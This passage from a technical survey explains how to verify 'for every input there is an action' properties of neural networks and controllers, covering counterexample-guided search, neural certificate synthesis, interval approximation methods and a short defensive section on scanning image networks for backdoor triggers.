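A witness can also come from a neural network trained to invert a system's dynamics. *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) reuses one system's barrier certificate for another system whose controls work differently. The certificate determines which next states are safe, and the network takes a desired next state and outputs an action intended to reach it. The paper also gives a condition under which the combination is provably correct and demonstrates the method in three case studies.

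For the drift, the exact inverse is u = y − x, where y is the desired next drift. Setting y = x/2 gives the witness −x/2 again. A learned inverse will be slightly off, and the acceptable error depends on the goal. The inverse must be exact at x = 2 to bring every drift into [−1, 1], but it can be wrong by as much as 1 and still keep the drift within [−2, 2] if its output is clipped to the limits of the correction.

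*Transfer Learning for Control Systems* (2024) sets a more demanding condition. For every pair of related states in two systems, and every action in the source system, there must be an action in the target system that keeps the next states related. One network learns which states count as related, and another, the interface function, supplies the matching action. If the paper's conditions hold, the two systems' outputs stay close whatever controller runs the source system. *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer* extends the idea to systems with random behaviour, whose outputs stay close only with a certain probability.

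Recourse has the same form. A recourse generator r takes a rejected applicant's features x and proposes a change r(x). Verifying r means checking that, for every rejected x in the population, the applicant can make the change r(x) and the model approves x + r(x). If the check succeeds, every rejected applicant has recourse, and r(x) is a change that would get them approved. An applicant for whom r fails may still have another way to get approved.

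### Strategies for matching runs

For properties such as generalized non-interference, the witness function takes whole runs of a program and returns a matching run. Verification tools often look for a strategy that builds the matching run step by step, using only the steps of the given runs so far. This can fail even when the property is true. Suppose a lamp may light up at some point in a run or never, and the first step of the matching run must record whether it ever will. Every run has a match, but no strategy can always choose the correct first step, because that choice depends on what happens later in the given run.

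The witness function is again discontinuous, because the first symbol of the match depends on infinitely many symbols of the given run. *Prophecies all the Way* (2025) points out that a Turing machine cannot compute such a function. The usual remedy is to give the strategy a prophecy, an extra variable that indicates whether the future of the given run has a certain property. Beutner and Finkbeiner proved that finitely many prophecies are enough to make the strategy method complete for ∀∃ formulas in HyperLTL. *Prophecies all the Way* extends this result to arbitrary quantifier prefixes.

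*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) instead trains the strategy with reinforcement learning. It replaces each "there exists" in a HyperLTL formula with a function of the runs quantified before it, turns the rest of the formula into a score, and trains neural policies to score highly. In one test, two agents had to reach their goals on a grid without colliding. The table compares HypRL on four maps with a shield, a separate program that blocks unsafe moves.

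| Map | Steps with shield | Steps with HypRL | Collisions with shield | Collisions with HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL's agents were usually faster, but they still collided occasionally on two maps, so the learned policies are not strictly witnesses. The training also doesn't match the formula, which requires the second agent to have a suitable path for every path of the first. Training chooses both agents' policies to make their joint score high, so a perfect score would show that the two can cooperate, but not that the second could cope with every path the first might take. *HyPOLE* (2026) applies the same replacement step to agents that observe only part of their surroundings.

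### "This controller is safe" and "a safe action exists"

The claim about a controller is stronger than the claim that a safe action exists, and it is usually the one that matters for a system about to go into use. A safe steering angle protects a car's passengers only if the car chooses it. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) therefore states its safety guarantee for a given control policy. If engineers retrain the controller, they have to prove the claim again.

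The claim that a safe action exists does not depend on a controller. Vertovec and colleagues verify barrier functions in this sense, so their result holds for every later controller, but each controller must still choose the safe actions. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) deal with this gap in highway driving in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They start with an abstract model of car control and a proof that no collision ever occurs in it, then ask what this implies for a concrete neural controller. The proof covers the network only as long as the network chooses actions the model allows.

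A controller's correction can also depend only on what the controller observes. Suppose the sensor in the running example reports the size of the drift but not its direction. A safe correction still exists for every drift, but the controller cannot distinguish x = 2, which requires −1, from x = −2, which requires 1, so no controller with this sensor is safe. If the sensor instead reports only the direction, a controller can always push by 1 in the opposite direction, and the error never exceeds 1.

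The two claims differ most when a proof attempt fails. A counterexample to a particular controller is a reason to improve it, whereas a counterexample to the existence claim is a state from which no controller can keep the machine safe. Engineers would then have to give the machine stronger actuators or keep it away from that state. Similarly, an auditor who wants to show that a lender's model leaves some applicants without recourse must show that the existence claim is false, which can't be done just by showing that recourse generators fail, however many are tried.

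## Alternating between two solvers: counterexample-guided search

When a proposed witness function fails at some input, a second query can look for an action that works there. An engineer can save that action, look for an input where none of the saved actions works, and repeat. A verifier that answers only existential queries can sometimes decide an alternating property exactly this way.

### The loop

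Take a property of the form "for every x there is a u with φ(x, u)". The procedure keeps a finite list of candidate values for u, which can start with any value, and repeats these steps:

1. Outer query: is there an x in the range at which every candidate on the list fails? If there is none, stop. The property is true.
2. Inner query: with x fixed at the value just found, is there any u with φ(x, u)? If there is none, stop. The property is false, and x is a counterexample.
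3. Otherwise, add the new u to the list and go back to step 1.

The search ends when either query is unsatisfiable. If it is the outer query, every x has a good u on the list; if it is the inner query, the particular x being tested has no good u at all. A satisfiable result only supplies a value for the next query.

In the running example, φ(x, u) means that u lies in [−1, 1] and N(x, u) ≤ 1. Starting from the correction 0, the search can go as follows:

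| Query | Corrections on the list | What the solver looks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (outer) | 0 | a drift in [−2, 2] at which the listed correction fails | x = 2 |
| 2 (inner) | 0 | a correction for x = 2 | u = −1 |
| 3 (outer) | 0, −1 | a drift at which both listed corrections fail | x = −2 |
| 4 (inner) | 0, −1 | a correction for x = −2 | u = 1 |
| 5 (outer) | 0, −1, 1 | a drift at which all three fail | none |

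Three outer and two inner queries prove the property. The correction −1 works for drifts from 0 to 2, and 1 works for drifts from −2 to 0, so the initial correction of 0 was unnecessary. The search doesn't require knowing that N is convex, which was necessary to settle the property with two queries at the ends of the range.

On [−2.5, 2.5], the first outer query may return x = 2.5. The inner query then finds no correction, which refutes the property after two queries. If the solver returns 2 and −2 first, the third outer query must return a drift above 2 or below −2, and the sixth query finds no correction for it.

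A successful search also produces a witness function, which maps each drift to the first correction on the list that works. In this example, the function is 0 for drifts from −1 to 1, −1 for drifts above 1, and 1 for drifts below −1. It is discontinuous, so no ReLU network computes it, but the proof does not require the witness function to be a ReLU network.

The outer query contains one copy of the network for each candidate. The fifth query above contains three copies with six ReLU units in total, and after 100 rounds a query would contain about 100 copies. Later rounds therefore tend to take longer than early ones.

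### When the loop stops

If u has only finitely many possible values, the loop always stops. Each new candidate works at an x where all the earlier ones failed, so no value enters the list twice. If u can be any real number, the loop may go on for ever. A simple case is the property

∀y ∈ [0, 1] ∃x: x = y.

The property is true, but the candidate x = 0.3 works only for y = 0.3. Any finite list of candidates leaves infinitely many values of y without a match, so the outer query is always satisfiable.

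Unlucky answers can cause the same problem in the running example. After the correction 0, the solver might return the drift 1.5 and then the correction −0.5, which works for drifts up to exactly 1.5. The next drift might be 1.75 with the correction −0.75, then 1.875 with −0.875, and so on, with the drifts approaching 2 but never reaching it.

One remedy is to search for the worst drift rather than any bad one. If the solver maximises the error that remains under the best listed correction, it first returns 2 or −2, then the opposite end, and the search finishes in five queries. This requires an optimiser instead of a yes-or-no verifier.

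The search is also guaranteed to end if the property has some slack. Suppose that errors up to 1.1 count as safe, but the inner query requires a correction with an error of at most 1. Every drift in [−2, 2] has such a correction. Since N changes by at most 0.1 when x changes by 0.1, each new correction also works for all drifts within 0.1 of the one it was chosen for. Any two drifts that the outer query returns are therefore more than 0.1 apart, so it can return at most 40 from [−2, 2]. This bound grows quickly as variables are added. With six drifts instead of one, the same argument gives a bound of 40⁶, or about 4 billion.

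### Candidates that depend on x

The list of candidates can hold expressions as well as numbers. For the property "every y has an x equal to it", the candidate x := y ends the search at once, because every y equals itself. *Counterexample-guided instantiation* is the general name for choosing such expressions in response to failures. *On Counterexample Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in CVC4* (2015) calls the use of plain constants simple but naive.

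*An Instantiation-Based Approach for Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic* (Reynolds, King and Kuncak, 2015) gives a rule for choosing expressions that always leads to an answer in linear real arithmetic with one alternation. The outer query is the same as before, but the inner query looks for a new pair (x, u) instead of fixing x. Every listed candidate must fail at this x, and u must work there. If the outer query has found an x where every listed candidate fails, but the inner query finds no pair, then no u works at any such x and the property is false.

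If there is such a pair, the procedure compares the lower bounds on u at that x and adds the largest one to the list as an expression in x. In the running example, the lower bounds are −1 − x and −1. Suppose the solver returns the pair (2, −1). At x = 2 the bounds are −3 and −1, so the procedure adds the constant −1, which works for drifts from 0 to 2. Suppose the next pair is (−2, 1). At x = −2 the bounds are 1 and −1, so the procedure adds the expression −1 − x, which works for drifts from −2 to 0. The next outer query is unsatisfiable.

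On [−2.5, 2.5], the search adds the same two expressions to the list. The outer query still finds drifts beyond 2, but the inner query finds no correction for any of them, which refutes the property.

The search must stop because the rule picks from a finite set of expressions and never picks the same one twice. The set is finite because the formula contains finitely many bounds, and no expression repeats because each new one works at the current x, where all the listed ones fail. In effect, the procedure carries out virtual substitution one candidate at a time and stops when it has enough candidates.

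Reynolds and colleagues also describe a rule that adds the midpoint between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. At x = 2 these bounds are −1 and 1 − x, so the midpoint is −x/2. This is the earlier witness function, which works on the whole range, so the search ends after one candidate.

Their implementation in the solver CVC4 outperformed other tools on standard problems from model checking, program analysis and program synthesis, but these results give little evidence of its speed on trained networks. The method can in principle be applied to networks, because the activation pattern at the pair (x, u) turns the network into linear inequalities. Each bound on u is then a linear function of x, which a verifier can place in front of the network as an extra layer. But a network with many units has a vast number of activation patterns, each with its own bounds, so the number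 of expressions, though finite, may still be far too large.

### Searching for certificates

The loop also works for properties with the prefix ∃∀ if the two solvers swap roles. One solver proposes a value for the ∃ variable, the other searches for an input at which that value fails, and the list now holds these inputs. In program synthesis, where the unknown is a program that must be correct on every input, this is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

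For example, take the claim that one correction u works for every drift x in [−2, 2]. The proposal u = 0 fails at x = 2. The only correction that works there is u = −1, which fails at x = −2, so the claim is false.

When the unknown is a neural certificate, such as a Lyapunov function with weights θ, the solver that proposes candidates is usually a training procedure, called the learner. Even for a fixed list of states, the conditions on θ contain products of unknown weights, so an ordinary verifier query cannot find θ. Gradient descent often can, but its failure does not prove that no suitable θ exists.

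*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) is an influential early version. It trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which here must be 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. The training loss adds up the violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. The solver dReal then searches the whole region, apart from a tiny ball around the target, for a state where V is not positive or does not fall. Any such state joins the training set. The controller starts from a standard linear design, because training from random values rarely finds a good controller.

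Some of these states may be false alarms because of dReal's numerical tolerance. Chang and colleagues point out that false alarms do no harm, since they only add training examples. If dReal reports no violation, there is none. The method produced certified controllers for tasks such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot, with larger certified regions than earlier methods. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses a mixed-integer linear program as the verifier instead, and applies the loop to a pendulum and to quadrotors in two and three dimensions.

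Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, built a general tool for certificates of seven kinds of property. They ran each of 17 test problems ten times from different random starting weights. Since the loop might never end, they stopped it after 25 rounds, or 100 for the two kinds that need a pair of functions. These are five of the results:

| What the certificate proves | State variables | Hidden neurons | Mean time | Part spent on learning | Successful runs |
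|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 3 | 10 | 0.45 s | almost none | 10 of 10 |
| Paths from a given set reach the target | 3 | 8 | 42 s | 0.03 s | 10 of 10 |
| Safety, with a trained controller | 3 | 15 | 12 s | 2.4 s | 9 of 10 |
| Safety | 8 | 10 | 124 s | 32 s | 7 of 10 |
| Reaching a goal safely and staying there, with a trained controller | 2 | 24, in two functions | 28 s | 9.4 s | 10 of 10 |

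Verification took most of the time in all five, although the networks were tiny. Times also varied widely between runs. The problem that averaged 42 seconds took between 1.3 and 312 seconds, depending on the starting weights.

When a system has a free action u, Edwards and colleagues train a controller alongside the certificate. The controller chooses u, which removes the inner "there exists" from ∃θ ∀x ∃u. The problem is then to find two sets of weights that satisfy a single "for all" condition, which is the form that the counterexample-guided loop handles.

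Work from 2025 and 2026 follows the same pattern:

- *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) used three-layer networks of width 64 for both the controller and the Lyapunov function. The loop needed 2 rounds for a platoon of vehicles, 3 for a formation of drones and 6 for a small electricity grid.
- *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) studied systems with random behaviour. It used hidden layers of 4 or 8 neurons and stopped after 10 rounds.
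- *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) compared three small architectures, the deepest with two nonlinear layers and five hidden neurons. The size needed depended more on how complicated the system's motion was than on the number of state variables. Deeper networks could certify harder systems but generally took longer.

A handful of rounds is often enough because one violation can correct the learner's mistake over a whole region. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* calls it surprising that an imprecise learner and a formal verifier work together so well. But the published successes may overstate how well the method works, since researchers choose the systems, the architectures and often the starting weights.

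According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the loop typically needs a carefully designed starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify. The paper recommends certified training instead, which penalises the network whenever the verifier's bounds fail to prove the condition on some box of states. If training cannot make the proof succeed on a box, the method splits the box. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, this gave a model that was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop. Building some conditions into the architecture can also help the verifier. *PolarNet* (2026) lists several methods whose networks are positive away from the target by construction, which removes one term from the training loss.

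### Decisions up to a small error

Replacing gradient descent with an exact search would let the loop also refute ∃∀ claims. But *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) notes that the usual loop is guaranteed to finish only on finite domains. Over the real numbers, it can keep proposing values that differ by less and less.

Their algorithm keeps a box containing all remaining possible values of the ∃ variables, rather than proposing single values, and uses each counterexample to shrink the box. For the claim that one correction works for every drift, the box starts as [−1, 1]. The drift 2 cuts it down to the single point −1, and the drift −2 then leaves nothing, so the claim is false. When counterexamples no longer shrink a box, the algorithm splits it in half and continues with both halves. It stops when every box is empty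 or when a box it cannot rule out is small enough.

The drawback is that the algorithm needs a tolerance δ, a small positive number that the user chooses. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that the formula has no solution, but "δ-satisfiable" means only that it has one after every inequality is relaxed by δ. When both answers are correct, the algorithm may return either.

This matters at the edge of the safe range. The negation of the safety property in the running example is that some drift leaves an error above 1 under every correction. On [−2, 2] this is false, but relaxing "above 1" to "at least 1 − δ" makes it true at x = 2, so the algorithm may answer either "unsatisfiable" or "δ-satisfiable". On [−2.5, 2.5] it must answer "δ-satisfiable", so that answer does not distinguish the two ranges. If errors up to 1.1 count as safe and δ is 0.01, "unsatisfiable" is the only correct answer on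 [−2, 2], and it proves the property.

False counterexamples are harmful here, unlike in training. A drift that does not violate the condition cuts nothing off the box, so the algorithm could stop cutting and accept a box that contains no solution. Kong and colleagues prevent this by requiring counterexamples to violate the condition by a margin larger than the solver's error but smaller than δ. They also adjust each counterexample towards a worse violation, which cuts off more of the box. On one minimisation problem with four variables, this adjustment reduced the solving time from 8.2 to 0.19 seconds, though it slowed the solver down on a few other problems.

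They used the algorithm to find Lyapunov functions for a pendulum in 44.2 seconds and for a system with a time-varying force in 26.5 seconds. Each function was quadratic with only three unknown coefficients. A neural certificate has far more unknowns, and halving the range of each of 30 weights once produces about a billion boxes.

In theory, the idea extends to any quantifier prefix. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) proves that if every variable has a bounded range, an algorithm can always report correctly either that a sentence is true or that a version of it strengthened by δ is false. The sentence can contain any computable function, including the exponential, so the result covers sigmoid and tanh networks.

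### Backdoor scanners

Looking for a backdoor trigger is also an ∃∀ search. An exact loop would keep a list of images and alternate between two queries. The first searches for a patch, with pixel values from the permitted palette, that makes the network output the attacker's class on every listed image. If no such patch exists, the network has no trigger of that shape. The second searches for an image on which the patch fails. If there is one, the loop adds it to the list and repeats; otherwise, the patch is a genuine trigger.

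In the small network built from the clauses (u ∨ v) and (¬u ∨ ¬v), with a palette of 0 and 1, the image v = 1 rules out the patch u = 0, and the image v = 0 rules out u = 1. Together, these two images prove that the network has no trigger.

Wurm describes existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse as outer searches over candidate triggers that test each candidate in a way that resembles verification. The outer search is heuristic, typically gradient descent on the pixel values. Even if it finds no trigger, one may exist, just as a learner may miss a valid certificate.

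Gradient descent can also settle on a value outside the palette, such as u = ½ in the small network. Wurm suggests that this may be one reason scanners sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. A scanner can avoid this error by rounding its candidate to the palette and retesting it with an exact verifier.

### How many queries the loop needs

The loop is consistent with the lower bound on existential queries because nothing limits it to a polynomial number of rounds. The bound applies even to procedures that, like the loop, base each query on earlier answers.

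A simple property shows how the number of rounds can explode. Let x and u each consist of n numbers between 0 and 1, and require every uᵢ to be within 0.4 of xᵢ:

∀x ∃u: |xᵢ − uᵢ| ≤ 0.4 for every i.

A small ReLU network can compute the largest of these differences. The property is true because we can choose u = x. But no constant u works for two different corners of the cube, because two corners differ by 1 in some coordinate, and that coordinate of u cannot be within 0.4 of both 0 and 1. The list therefore needs at least 2ⁿ constants, which is more than a million for n = 20.

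Here the expression u := x ends the search immediately. But unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some true properties need very long lists of candidates, even if the candidates are expressions and however well the solver chooses them. This follows from the argument that some true properties have no witness network of practical size, which also applies to lists because one outer query checks a whole list.

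## Proving or refuting with inner and outer approximations

A counterexample-guided loop can run for a very long time before it proves or refutes a property. If "unknown" is an acceptable answer, there are tests that take less computation. Some can only refute an alternating property and others can only prove it, but each uses a query without alternation.

### One query to refute, several cells to prove

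We can refute "for every x there is a u with φ(x, u)" with one query by fixing an x and checking that no u satisfies φ(x, u). In the running example, x = 2.5 is such a counterexample on the wide range. If the query is satisfiable, that x is not a counterexample, but another x may be.

To prove the property, cut the range of x into cells and find for each cell one u that works throughout it. Three cells are enough for the drifts in [−2, 2]:

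| Cell of drifts | Correction | Values of x + u | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | 1 | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| [−1, 1] | 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| [1, 2] | −1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

Each row requires one existential query, which searches the cell for a drift that gives an error above 1. All three queries are unsatisfiable and the cells cover the range, so the property holds. Each of these queries contains one copy of the network, whereas the loop's outer query needs one copy for each correction on its list.

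An algorithm can combine the two tests by first looking for a correction at the midpoint of a cell. If there is none, the property is false. If there is one, the algorithm checks it on the whole cell. If the correction fails somewhere in the cell, the algorithm cuts the cell in half and repeats the process on each half.

The verifier's choice of correction matters. At the midpoint −1.5 of the first cell, every correction from 0.5 to 1 works, but only 1 works on the whole cell. If the verifier returned 0.5, the error at −2 would be 1.5. Requiring an error of at most 0.5 at the midpoint avoids this. No drift in the cell is more than 0.5 from the midpoint, and N changes by at most as much as x does, so the error stays within 1 on the whole cell. Here, only u = 1 meets the requirement.

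The choice for each cell can also be a controller instead of a fixed action. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) divides the states into cells and the possible controllers into parts. For each safe cell, it proves that some part of the controllers keeps the system inside the safe cells. If it finds no such part, it counts the cell as unsafe.

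### The number of cells

If the property has some slack, a fine enough fixed grid will always succeed. If errors up to 1.1 count as safe, a correction with an error of at most 1 at the midpoint of a cell also works for all drifts within 0.1 of that midpoint, as in the counterexample-guided loop. Cells of width 0.2 are therefore narrow enough, and 20 of them cover [−2, 2]. A network whose output changes ten times as fast may need 200 cells.

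The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables under "for all". With ten cells per axis, six variables make a million cells, or eleven and a half days at one second per query. Twelve variables, as in the model of a quadrotor in space, make 10¹² cells and take more than 31,000 years. Subdividing only the cells that fail saves many queries when most of the range is easy to verify. Extra action variables make each query harder, but they add no cells because the verifier searches over them.

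### Bounds on what the controller can reach

Set-based methods calculate with sets of values. An outer approximation of a set contains all of it and perhaps more, and an inner approximation contains only points that belong to it. For a given drift, the relevant set is all the errors that corrections can produce. No correction works if an outer approximation of this set contains no safe error, and some correction works if an inner approximation contains one.

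Suppose that a method can be wrong by 0.2 at each end of the interval:

| Drift | Errors the controller can produce | Outer approximation | Inner approximation | Is there a correction with error at most 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 | yes |
| 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.9 | 0.7 to 3.1 | 1.1 to 2.7 | unknown |
| 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 3.7 | 1.7 to 3.3 | no |

For a drift of 1.9 the true answer is yes, but neither approximation is tight enough to establish it.

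For a purely universal property, the two approximations swap roles. In *RINO*, a 2022 paper about a tool of the same name, Goubault and Putot analyze a neural-controlled system whose first variable must never exceed 1. The outer approximation exceeds this limit, which indicates only a possible violation, since the system might never reach the values above 1. The inner approximation also exceeds it, which proves a violation.

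### The mean-value construction

To prove an alternating property on a whole cell, a method has to find what the controller can reach whatever x is. Goubault and Putot do this with bounds on slopes. Let f(x, u) be a differentiable function with one output, and let c be its value when x and u are at the centres of their ranges. Suppose that x can differ from its centre by r and u by s. Suppose also that the slope of f in x has a size between a₋ and a₊, and the slope in u a size between b₋ and b₊. Then

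- for every x, some u produces each value within b₋s − a₊r of c;
- no value further than b₊s − a₋r from c has a suitable u for every x.

If one of these distances is negative, the corresponding set is empty. Each distance compares how far x and u can move the output. Moving x can push the output away by at most a₊r, and moving u can push it back by at least b₋s, so the controller can offset x and still move the output by at least b₋s − a₊r when this difference is nonnegative.

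N has a kink where x + u = 0, so we use the signed error x + u, which is safe between −1 and 1. The property then says that for every x there are a correction u and a safe value z, both in [−1, 1], with x + u − z = 0. Because z is under "there exists", its range adds to the range of u. With exact slopes of 1, the distance for drifts in [−2, 2] is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The controller can therefore reach only one value of x + u − z for every drift, and it is 0, the value the property requires.

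Now suppose the method knows only that the slopes in x and u lie between 0.99 and 1.01:

| Drifts | Values of x + u − z certainly reachable for every drift | Values possibly reachable for every drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1.9, 1.9] | −0.071 to 0.071 | −0.129 to 0.129 | property true |
| [−2, 2] | none | −0.03 to 0.03 | unknown |
| [−2.5, 2.5] | none | none | property false |

The method is undecided whenever the largest drift is between about 1.97 and 2.03.

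This construction can succeed where cells with fixed actions fail. One example is the property that for every x in [−0.5, 0.5] there is a u in [−1, 1] with x + u = 0. No finite list of fixed values for u is enough, as with "every y has an x equal to it". The mean-value distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which proves that a suitable u exists for every x but does not give its value.

The earlier example with n coordinates, where each uᵢ must be within 0.4 of xᵢ, also becomes easy. The distance for each coordinate is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, so n = 20 takes twenty short calculations instead of a list of over a million candidates.

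### Finding all the inputs that satisfy a formula

Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, combine these bounds with cells. Their method sorts the cells of x into those inside the solution set, those outside it and those it cannot decide, and it cuts the undecided cells further until they reach a minimum width. Their worked example looks for the numbers x such that

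for every p in [0, ¼], the value p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) lies in [−¼, ¼].

On the cell [17/18, 19/18], the value at the centre is 1/64, or about 0.016. Changing x moves it by at most 0.130, and changing p moves it by at most 0.063. The value therefore stays between −0.18 and 0.21, so the whole cell is inside. On the cell [0, ½], the value at the centre is 3.625. With p fixed at ⅛, changing x lowers it by at most 2.75, so it stays above ¼ and the whole cell is outside.

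The undecided share depends on which variables the method cuts into pieces:

| Smallest piece | Undecided, cutting only x | Undecided, cutting x and p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 6.0% | 0.0% |

Using finer cells for x cannot reduce the undecided share below 6 per cent, because every calculation still uses the whole interval for p. Dividing p's interval as well removes this limit, but increases the time for the last row from 0.16 to 31 seconds. On a problem about points that a moving robot arm never comes near, dividing p's interval reduced the undecided share from 93 to 9.2 per cent and increased the time from 0.17 to 5.3 seconds.

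Cutting the range of a "there exists" variable into pieces needs more care. Goubault and colleagues point out that for every x in [−1, 1] there is a y in [−1, 1] with x + y = 0, but this is false if y must come from [−1, 0] alone or from [0, 1] alone. A statement can therefore fail on every piece of the y range and still hold on the whole range. When they cut the ranges of both kinds of variable, they fix each "there exists" variable at the midpoint of one of its pieces, which leaves a purely universal question, as in the method with one action per cell.

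### Longer prefixes and several outputs

Goubault and Putot's *Inner and outer approximate quantifier elimination for general reachability problems* (2024) calls this line of work approximate quantifier elimination. Exact elimination produces a formula for all the solutions, while approximate elimination produces one set contained in the solution set and another that contains it. Goubault and Putot's *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (2023) extends the construction to any quantifier prefix.

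For linear functions with one output, their rule is exact and amounts to keeping a running total from the innermost quantifier outwards. A variable under "there exists" adds the amount by which it can move the output, and one under "for all" subtracts it. The total must never fall below zero. In the running example with a push of up to 0.5 after the correction, the safe range adds 1, the push subtracts 0.5 and the correction adds 1, which leaves 1.5. Drifts up to 2 would subtract 2 and make the total negative, so the property is false. The largest drift the rule allows is 1.5, the same value that elimination found.

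The method handled a random linear function with 2,000 variables and 1,000 "for all, there exists" pairs in 28 seconds. A nonlinear motion-planning problem with 104 variables took 149 seconds. These times do not conflict with the hardness results, because a linear function with one output is an easy case, and for nonlinear functions the method may return bounds too loose to be useful.

One of the nonlinear examples is a Dubins vehicle, a simple model of a car that moves at constant speed and can steer. The problem is to find which positions along the road the car can reach within half a second, for some starting point and steering, whatever a small disturbance does. The positions from −0.095 to 0.590 are certainly reachable, and no position outside −0.100 to 0.605 is reachable. Mathematica's exact elimination, applied to a polynomial approximation of the car's motion, gave −0.1 to 0.595 in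 about 25 seconds. It ran out of time on the full problem, which also includes the sideways position and the angle. *Inner and outer approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, published in 2026, adds methods that give tighter bounds.

Inner approximations are harder to compute for networks with several outputs, because the same action may have to work for all of them, as in the network that outputs (x + u, x + u). Goubault and Putot therefore assign each "there exists" variable to one output and treat it as a "for all" variable in the others, which makes the approximation sound but conservative. In one linear example with two outputs, the true set lay between an inner rectangle of area 24 and an outer rectangle of area 120.

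### Results for neural controllers

RINO applies the construction to systems with a neural controller, by treating the network as one more function with bounded slopes. It works only for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, and Goubault and Putot leave ReLU networks to future work. These are some of its results for the value of one variable at the end of a run:

| System | Controller's hidden layers | Outer interval | Inner interval | Time |
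|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car gaining momentum to climb a hill (in discrete steps) | 2 of 200 units | −0.871 to −0.683 | −0.825 to −0.730 | 35 s |
| Four-variable oscillator, first variable | 3 of 20 units | 0.022 to 0.048 | 0.029 to 0.042 | 1.6 s |
| Same oscillator, third variable | 3 of 20 units | −0.372 to −0.343 | none | 1.6 s |
| Two-variable test system, first variable | 3 of 20 units | 0.102 to 0.153 | 0.121 to 0.134 | 0.6 s |

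RINO found outer intervals for every variable in all ten of the main benchmarks, but it found inner intervals for every variable in only one, the car on the hill. Proving existence this way is therefore harder than refuting it. The benchmarks had no variable under "for all", because they only covered which states the system could reach from some starting point. They show that the slope bounds can handle small networks, but they do not test properties that alternate between "for all" and "there exists".

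### Approximating the safe pairs of state and action

Another approach starts from a set of outputs and works back to its preimage, the set of all inputs whose outputs fall in that set. In the running example, the preimage of "error at most 1" is the band of pairs (x, u) with −1 ≤ x + u ≤ 1, within the ranges of x and u. Projecting the band onto the x axis, by dropping u from each pair, gives exactly the drifts that some correction can repair.

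Approximations of the preimage work in the same way. If the projection of an inner approximation covers the whole range of drifts, the property is true. If the projection of an outer approximation leaves out some drift in the range, that drift is a counterexample. The approximations consist of regions with flat sides, so projecting them means eliminating variables from linear inequalities that don't include the network's hidden units.

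*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that computes outer approximations and is now part of α,β-CROWN. It bounds how far the preimage can extend in a chosen direction of the input space. If that direction is along x, the bound applies directly to the projection. In the running example, the first hidden unit is at least x + u and the second is at least 0, so an error of at most 1 requires x + u ≤ 1. Since u is at least −1, x is at most 2. This bound alone refutes the property on [−2.5, 2.5].

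Such bounds describe a convex region, so they would not show a gap of unrepairable drifts in the middle of the range unless the method also splits the inputs. On a standard control problem with two state variables, INVPROP was 2.5 times faster than earlier work and its approximations were over 2,500 times tighter. For a quadrotor with six state variables, they were 257 times tighter. A trained policy chose the action in these tests, so the sets contained states that lead to a collision under that policy, rather than states without any safe action.

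*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both kinds of approximation for ReLU networks. It replaces each undecided unit by linear bounds, which turns the output condition into linear inequalities on the inputs. In the running example, the upper bounds on the two units over the whole rectangle of drifts and corrections are (x + u + 3)/2 and (3 − x − u)/2. These add up to 3 everywhere, so they don't guarantee an error of at most 1 for any pair, and the first inner approximation is empty. PREMAP then splits the region, either along an input or where some unit switches on. Splitting where x + u = 0 makes both units exactly linear, and the inner approximation becomes the whole band. Its projection is [−2, 2], which proves the property.

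PREMAP chooses its splits to improve the volume of the approximation, but a large volume does not ensure that the projection covers every drift. The drifts beyond 1.9 in either direction have very few good corrections and account for only 0.25 per cent of the band's area. An inner approximation could cover the other 99.75 per cent and still prove nothing about them. For an alternating property, it would be better to split wherever the projection still has gaps.

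The number of inputs is also a limit, because splitting each of d inputs once produces 2ᵈ regions. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, describe PREMAP as limited to fully connected networks with a moderate number of dimensions. Their successor to it, PREMAP2, can analyse patch attacks on convolutional image networks.

### When there is no margin

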